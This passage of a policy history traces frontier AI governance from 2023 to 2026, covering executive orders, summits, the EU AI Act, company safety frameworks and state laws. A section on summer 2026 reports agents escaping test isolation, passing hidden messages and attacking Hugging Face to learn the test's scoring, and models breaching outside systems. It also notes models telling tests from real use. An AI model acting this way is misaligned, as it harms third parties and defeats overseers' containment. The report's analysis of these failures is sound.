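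The order was the first American rule aimed at the training of general-purpose models. Under it, the government would have learned when a company had found something dangerous, but it gained no new power to make the company stop. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start collecting reports, so no company had to file one in 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

On the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, released a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including through independent outside testing, and watch for misuse after release. They should also report on what their models can do, protect the weights, and share information about incidents. They should not develop or deploy systems in ways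 that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but the G7 left developers to judge what counts as substantial.

No company had to sign the code, and no G7 country promised to enforce it. A policymaker said in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* that binding international rules were unlikely soon, and that the code was meant to establish basic principles and a common language for more ambitious proposals later. The G7's instructions to developers were more detailed than the OECD's in 2019, but no more binding.

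### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

At the summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentional or not, and that the developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility for their safety. They named testing and evaluation as ways to meet that responsibility.

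The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies, support a research network and meet again. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities, but required nothing of them. Despite their rivalry, the United States and China agreed on a description of the danger, but they were still far from agreeing on what a developer had to do about it.

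The summit's most practical result was two new public bodies. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November. As part of NIST, it was to turn the agency's risk management framework into specific tests and safeguards, which federal agencies could use in writing rules. Britain set out plans for its own AI Safety Institute the next day. The British institute would test new models itself, with priority access to public computing power, and would publish its work.

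Seven leading developers from Britain, France and the United States agreed to let the British institute test their next models before release, according to CSIS. China was not part of the agreement. A government laboratory with its own staff was considerably better than testers the developer picked. But the agreement was voluntary, and the institute was not a regulator, so it could not demand a model, keep one for as long as it needed or block a release.

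### The EU deal and OpenAI's framework

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December. They dropped the Council's plan to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and wrote separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Developers of all such models would have to document them, give the necessary information to companies building on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. A small firm building a hiring tool on GPT-4, for example, would be able to get some of the information it needed from OpenAI. Developers who published their models' weights would be exempt from some of these duties.

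Models that posed "systemic risk" would face further rules, and the EU would presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP posed such a risk. GPT-4 was over this threshold, though well under the American one. Developers of these models would have to evaluate and red-team them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. A new AI Office inside the European Commission would supervise compliance.

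The deal would give Europe a legal duty to test and an authority to enforce it, two of the pieces missing in March. But it applied to models that companies put on the market, and it set no level of danger at which training had to stop. It was also only a political agreement. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. It resembled Anthropic's policy but gave each model four grades, for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act alone. Each grade could be low, medium, high or critical, and the worst became the model's overall grade. If a model still scored "high" after OpenAI added safeguards, the company could keep developing it but could not release it. If it still scored "critical", OpenAI could not develop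 it further.

OpenAI promised to test at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic had promised to test at least once per fourfold increase. An internal safety group would make recommendations, the chief executive or someone he appointed would decide, and the board could overrule the decision. A month earlier, pressure from staff and investors had made the directors reverse their dismissal of Altman, so it was doubtful how freely they could use that power. Independent auditors would review the results, but on a schedule set by OpenAI.

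### The position in December compared with March

The table puts the ten texts to the same five questions as the instruments of March, as they stood at the end of 2023.

| Text | Covers building? | Fixes a stopping point? | Provides an outside check? | Binds anyone? | Applies across companies and countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July) | In part, for models beyond the frontier of the day | No | Testers chosen by the company | No | 15 companies, mostly American |
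| China's interim measures (August) | In part, through duties on training data | Officials can block or suspend a service | Registration and security assessment | Yes | Services for the public in mainland China |
| Anthropic's policy (September) | Yes | Yes | Security reviews only | No | One company |
| Partnership on AI guidance (October) | Yes, in general terms | Left to the developer | Recommended | No | Any developer that chooses to use it |
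| UK list (October) | Yes | Developers should set their own | Recommended | No | Any developer that chooses to use it |
| G7 code (October) | Yes, in general terms | No | Recommended | No | Seven countries and the EU |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October) | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | No | Government would see test results | Reports due from 2024 | Companies under US law |
| Bletchley Declaration (November) | Yes, in general terms | No | No | No | 28 countries and the EU |
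| EU AI Act deal (December) | Yes, for models put on the market | No | A new AI Office | Not yet law | Would cover every company selling in the EU |
| OpenAI's framework (December) | Yes | Yes | Audits on OpenAI's schedule | No | One company |

The biggest change since March, shown in the first column, was that by December officials in Washington, London and Brussels were all writing about the training of large general-purpose models. Earlier government texts had mostly dealt with uses of AI or with risk in general. Outside checks had also improved, since Britain now had a public body that could test a model if the developer cooperated.

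Binding rules progressed much less. China already had some in March, and the American and European ones were still to come. The countries with the most advanced developers had so far relied on promises that those developers could withdraw.

The two stopping points were new, but each company had set its own. Anthropic and OpenAI used different levels, watched for different dangers and tested at different intervals. OpenAI graded persuasion, for example, but Anthropic did not. The same model could therefore trigger a pause at one company and go ahead at the other, and an auditor would have had to judge each company by its own rules.

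## Company promises and national laws from 2024 to 2026

By May 2024, 16 companies had promised to write rules like Anthropic's and OpenAI's on when to stop building a model. By late 2026, the EU and three American states had turned parts of these promises into law. By then, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and AI agents from several companies had escaped from tests meant to contain them.

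### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted a second AI summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the main American developers, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later, including the chip designer Nvidia.

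Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it would keep its models below them. The company would assess risks throughout a model's life, including before and during training. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

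This promise came closer to the open letter's request than any earlier promise by rival companies. It covered building models, included a stopping point, and was accepted by companies from several countries, including a Chinese developer. But each company would choose its own thresholds, and no government could enforce the promise. The commitments on outside checks were especially weak. Companies agreed only to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders took part.

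METR, whose staff had tested GPT-4, compared the resulting documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found 12 companies with published policies, which left eight of the 20 Seoul signatories without one. Most of the policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, typically including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also generally described how the company would secure model weights, what safeguards it would apply before release, and when it would halt deployment or further development. METR did not judge whether any of the policies would work, and companies used similar headings for promises of very different strength.

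A company could also publish a framework and then release a model without showing that it had followed the framework. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) pointed out that Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Meta broke no promise by doing so, because the framework did not commit it to publishing one. Mistral had published a way of filtering users' inputs but no further tests of dangerous capabilities.

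### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most systematic check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments of July 2023 into a detailed rubric and used it to score 16 companies, based on what each had publicly disclosed. The 16 were the original 15 and Apple, which joined in 2024.

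The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero for weight security means that the company had published nothing that would count as evidence. A company with excellent security might have scored zero because it chose not to discuss it publicly. The study therefore measured whether outsiders could tell that a company had kept its promise. Wang and colleagues considered this a fault in the commitments themselves, and recommended that companies disclose how they meet each promise in a form that others can verify. A company can describe who has access to its weights, and have an auditor confirm it, without revealing details that would help someone steal them.

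The Future of Life Institute began grading companies in its *AI Safety Index* in 2024. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, and independent experts used it to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that might surpass human abilities.

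The institute is not neutral, as it has campaigned for stricter rules throughout, although the experts set the grades. The grades also depend more on judgement than Wang's scores do. For example, someone who doubts that AI will soon surpass human abilities might not mark a company down for lacking a plan. But the two studies assessed different things, and both found a wide gap between the best company and the rest, which voluntary promises had done little to close.

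### How the safety frameworks changed

The companies with the most detailed frameworks kept revising them, sometimes making the rules stricter. Google DeepMind published its first framework just before the Seoul summit and later added thresholds for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. This conditional promise worked roughly as intended, since the company accepted an extra burden without proof of the risk.

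Other revisions gave companies more freedom. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It dropped persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and replaced the four grades with two thresholds, "high" and "critical". It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

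Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 the company had promised to stop training a model that was getting too dangerous until the safeguards for the next level were ready, whatever its competitors were doing. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

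The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic replaced its old promise with a promise to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, and regular Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards deal with the danger. Outside reviewers would examine some of the Risk Reports.

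Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped in 2023. And it thought no single company could meet some of the security requirements for the most advanced models, such as keeping out the best-equipped state hackers. It added that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

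The last argument is the payoff problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019, which a company now gives as a reason to change its own rules. The argument is serious, but every developer can make it, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Another problem is that the exception applies to close races, when the leader takes the least care in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, raised a more practical objection in *Time*, warning that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Detailed risk reports could partly make up for this, because outsiders would at least see the danger growing. But those outsiders would have to persuade Anthropic to act, whereas under the old policy they could have pointed to a rule.

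### From Washington's reporting rule to the EU's code

The American government could have filled the gap with Executive Order 14110. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the order for regular reporting, but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Six months later, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework that specifically governed how companies developed or released open-weight models.

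The EU went ahead with its rules on general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The AI Act only briefly describes the duties of companies whose models pose systemic risk, so the Commission had independent experts write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. A company can sign the code to show that it complies with the Act, or comply in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act.

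The chapter on safety and security resembles a company's own framework, with a regulator reading over its shoulder. Suppose a developer is planning a model that will take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, three times the threshold:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends.
2. It analyses four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
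3. It compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk that it has defined in its framework. If the risk is unacceptable, it does not go ahead with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk.
4. It has independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.
5. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.
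6. It reports serious incidents afterwards. The first report is due within two days if the model has disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The third step is close to what the letter called for, because it gives a regulator a stopping rule to enforce. The developer still writes the criteria, but must justify them to officials who can disagree. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, have its own experts evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

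Most of these powers apply only to models on the European market, so the Commission could do much less about a dangerous model that a developer trained and kept for internal use in California.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

American states began writing their own AI rules while the federal government was pulling back. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

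A year after vetoing a stricter bill, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model when they release it, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

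SB 53 mostly requires companies to do what the Seoul signatories had promised, but a company that ignores its published framework is now breaking the law. California did not set a level of danger at which a company must stop, so a company with a vague framework has little risk of violating the law. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the legislature dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and has a dedicated office to oversee them.

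| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | AI Office; independent evaluators under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and critical incidents | None required; companies describe their use of outside assessors | $1 million per violation |
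| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | A state office, but no compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million in California. The company takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. A fine that small can still matter if it comes with a public finding that the company broke its own safety rules, but it would not outweigh the profit from releasing a major model early.

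The California and New York laws don't require audits, which were one of the letter's central requests. Illinois has since passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers, but the auditors will still lack a common standard as long as each company writes its own framework.

The federal government may also try to overturn the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them, they remain the strictest American rules on the development of frontier models.

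### The test incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. An agent is an AI system that can plan and complete multi-step tasks using software tools. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from each other, but they escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

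METR investigated the incident and described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026). About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

Hugging Face's security staff provided the outside check on OpenAI's agents, raising the alarm before OpenAI did. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

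Anthropic had a similar problem with a simpler cause. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a configuration error gave models under evaluation access to the internet, and that they reached other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July, some from tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth case, and Meta has reported a model that reached beyond its test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

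In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a website for Medicare statistics. A government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. Biometric Update notes that all of these incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers.

| Incident | Safeguard that failed | Who found out or disclosed it |
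|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Isolation of the agents from the internet and each other | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later |
| Anthropic models and outside organisations | A wrong setting left internet access open | Anthropic disclosed the breaches, some after several months |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare site | Limits on what the agent could reach | The prime minister confirmed it publicly |

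In each case, an ordinary safeguard failed. Companies had written their frameworks largely to prevent thieves from stealing weights and customers from misusing released models. But in a cyber evaluation, the developer gives a capable model hacking tools and a target, so the test itself is dangerous if the model is poorly isolated. The frameworks called for more and harder testing, but most of their detail concerned what to do with the results, not how to contain the model during the tests.

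The new laws would not have helped much either. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the attack meets these conditions. The European code covers cyberattacks more clearly, but the AI Act's duties apply to models on the market, and the Commission could not yet impose fines in July.

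The companies told the public that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, enough access to write their own accounts, far more than ARC received for GPT-4. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This was a safety pause by a leading developer, which many people in 2023 thought would never happen. But OpenAI decided the pause's length and scope, and it acted after the attack rather than in response to a test result warning that one might happen.

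Most countries are poorly prepared to receive such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, without ranking them, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the assessment, with contributors from many Chinese companies. It gives governments credit for arrangements they have announced, but announcements may be weak evidence of how those arrangements work in an emergency.

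Better reporting would still come too late for some dangers. Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, argued in a paper that November that releasing a capable enough model changes the threat to everyone before any incident occurs. According to Biometric Update, he proposes that developers confidentially notify a regulator, assess the risk, and limit who can use the model, but only when the model has a serious cyber capability and exposure is foreseeable. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict their models' most advanced hacking abilities to users whose identity they have verified, though each company sets its own criteria for who qualifies.

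### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The White House had been worried about the cyber abilities of these models before the summer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting serious flaws in software. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, this release and a cyber model from OpenAI reshaped the administration's approach to AI.

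The administration had trouble deciding how far to go. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order in the Oval Office, then abruptly cancelled the signing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributed the cancellation to overnight pressure from Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a very similar order, which gave the government up to 30 days with a new model, where earlier drafts had reportedly given it up to 90.

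The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gives several agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, decides.
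3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences.

Every step of the framework is voluntary for developers, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence or approval for developing or releasing a model. Developers may give the government access up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, a period counted back from partner access, not public release. If a company planned to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September at the earliest. The company could then release it to the public whenever it liked.

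The new order targets risk more directly than the Biden order Trump had revoked, but it is weaker because companies can ignore it. Biden's order required companies to report, and it used computing power as a rough sign of danger. Under the new order, the NSA will test what a model can do, which is the kind of threshold Altman preferred in 2023. But the tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help design a biological virus would not qualify on that ground. The criteria are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible. The White House also did not say how it would choose trusted partners, as Mondaq pointed out.

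The order's other, more conventional provisions require agencies to strengthen their own computer defences and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. They also direct prosecutors to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

The leading developers were already doing some of what Trump's executive order asked. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On the day of the order, OpenAI went further than Trump had, calling for compulsory testing by that centre before release, independent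 audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder suspected that OpenAI was acting from both real concern and self-interest, much as critics of licensing had in 2023.

That same month, the government showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. After reports that someone had bypassed a safeguard, officials ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The episode also raised questions about what evidence the officials had and how anyone could review their decision, which a published protocol would have answered in advance.

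The administration finished the voluntary framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described a White House meeting that month with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, and reported that smaller AI developers were unhappy about the secrecy. The framework was still private in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

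By mid-October, outsiders could not say which models the arrangement covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* raised all three points and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The last point matters especially to Britain, because its institute depends on developers' willingness to hand over models before release. Secrecy makes sense for the tests but is harder to justify for the rules about who must do what.

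### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed a document that some news reports called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and others called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These names are the first and second halves of its full title, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The White House posted the document under the first name. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, used only the second for the same four-point plan. Reports also disagree about whether the document has one page or two, because some counted the page of signatures.

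The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a separate executive order, issued the same day as the accord, in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The order places no safety duties on companies.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and of the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

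- controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep its models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved

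The clause about hacking was presumably a response to the summer's incidents, since three of the signatories had disclosed them. The accord applies to training as well as release. It also contains a firmer promise of outside auditing than the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies promised only that outsiders would help red-team their models.

However, the auditor will only assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a filter to catch 90% of requests for help with weapons, and it does, the auditor can approve it even if the remaining 10% would be enough for a disaster. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the companies also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. The audit reports go to the board, and nothing in the four layers requires companies to send them to a regulator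 or the public. The companies promise to fix the problems they find, but not to stop training while they do so.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Zuckerberg, who had helped to stop the May order, welcomed it as a significant step that should give people more confidence. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, by Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, described the accord as a positive step in many ways but said it left questions about frontier AI unanswered. The accord is at most a promise to set up an audit process before anyone has agreed what a company must do to pass.

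The companies agreed to meet regularly to write common standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027.

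## International agreement from 2024 to 2026

European and American rules on frontier models apply only to companies that build or sell models there. From 2024, governments tried to extend common rules across borders through joint tests, a treaty, scientific panels and declarations. By late November 2026, they had agreed on much of the vocabulary and some testing methods, but not on a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

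### The network of safety institutes

Government testers made the most practical progress, beginning with agreements between pairs of countries. The *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), describes one such agreement, in which the two governments planned for their AI safety institutes to work together as part of a growing network. Nine countries and the European Union launched that network in San Francisco in November 2024. The members included the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

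The institutes wanted to know whether laboratories in different countries would get the same result from the same test. In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, which Singapore led, testers put harmful requests to two models in ten languages. The models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and the software that marked the answers made enough mistakes to need human checking. The third exercise, in July 2025, focused on agents, including leaks of private data, fraud and cyberattacks.

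Two laboratories can test the same model on the same task and report opposite results because they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model can break into a test server on 5% of its attempts. A laboratory that allows 10 attempts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one success. With 100 attempts, the chance is over 99%. The first laboratory will probably report that the model failed, and the second will almost certainly report that it succeeded.

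In February 2026 the network published a consensus on automated evaluations, tests in which software sets the tasks and marks the answers. Such agreement is necessary because an auditor needs an accepted way to run a test before failing anyone on the result. The consensus does not settle how much danger is acceptable. Two institutes could agree that a model completes 30% of the steps in a cyberattack, and their governments could still disagree about whether to allow its release.

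The British and American institutes also depend on companies to let them test models. The EU's AI Office is an exception, since the Commission can now order evaluations of models on the European market. The institutes' international network measures models and leaves decisions about them to others, and its name now reflects that. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

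### The Council of Europe convention

The only binding treaty of the period was the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Signatories must also ratify the convention to be bound by it, and it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

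A state that ratifies the treaty must make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, such as a developer selling a chatbot to the public, the state can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" towards the same ends. A government that thinks its existing laws are good enough could choose the second option and change very little.

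The convention requires governments to have risks assessed and, where appropriate, to require testing before a system's first use. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it covers research on systems not yet available for use only if the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer might argue that this exception applies to an agent that escapes from a test and opens a public health website, but it would not apply to an ordinary training run of any size. The treaty therefore covers governments' use of AI fairly well but does little to regulate how OpenAI or Google builds a model, which was the subject of the 2023 letter.

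### The Paris summit of February 2025

France hosted the third AI summit in Paris in February 2025 and broadened the agenda from safety to investment, jobs and the environment. The signatories of the closing statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information. They did not ask companies to account for the safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories had promised to publish by the Paris summit.

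China, India, Germany and France signed the declaration at the AI Action Summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* gives the number of signatory countries as 61, while Start Magazine's *AI Action Summit Declaration* lists 58 states, followed by organisations.

Britain's spokesperson wanted the statement to offer more practical clarity on global governance and thought it avoided harder questions about national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The prime minister's office told Reuters that Britain would only sign initiatives in its national interest, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported.

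The United States did not immediately give a reason, but Vice President JD Vance had made its position fairly clear in his speech to the summit. Aktuálně.cz reports that he wanted rules that help the technology develop, warned that a new industrial revolution would not happen if governments stopped developers from taking risks, and said America intended to keep its lead.

These objections conflicted. A firmer text on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would probably have made the Trump administration even less willing to. China had given up little by signing, because the statement contained no obligation that anyone could check.

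### Scientific reports and the United Nations

Governments had more success agreeing on evidence. At Bletchley they commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. About 100 experts work on it, with advice from people nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises research on what general-purpose models can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations.

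The 2026 edition warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Shevlane and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2023, when it was mostly a worry about future models. This matters for any international protocol, because countries that share a testing method will all miss the abilities it fails to detect.

In August 2025 the UN set up its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The panel resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues had proposed, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and it soon met political interference, one of the difficulties they had foreseen. When the General Assembly voted on the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour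 and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The same UN resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Nearly every country can take part, including many that did not attend the Bletchley summit or belong to the network of institutes. The General Assembly designed it for exchanging experience and gave it no power to adopt rules for developers.

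Researchers have also tried to agree on what they still need to find out. For the first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments, including Americans and Chinese, sorted the open problems into three groups: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems after release. Another Singapore Consensus on research priorities followed in 2026. Rivals can share this kind of work without giving up much advantage. For example, two competing companies would both benefit from a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers. But a research agenda does not limit what anyone builds while the problems remain unsolved.

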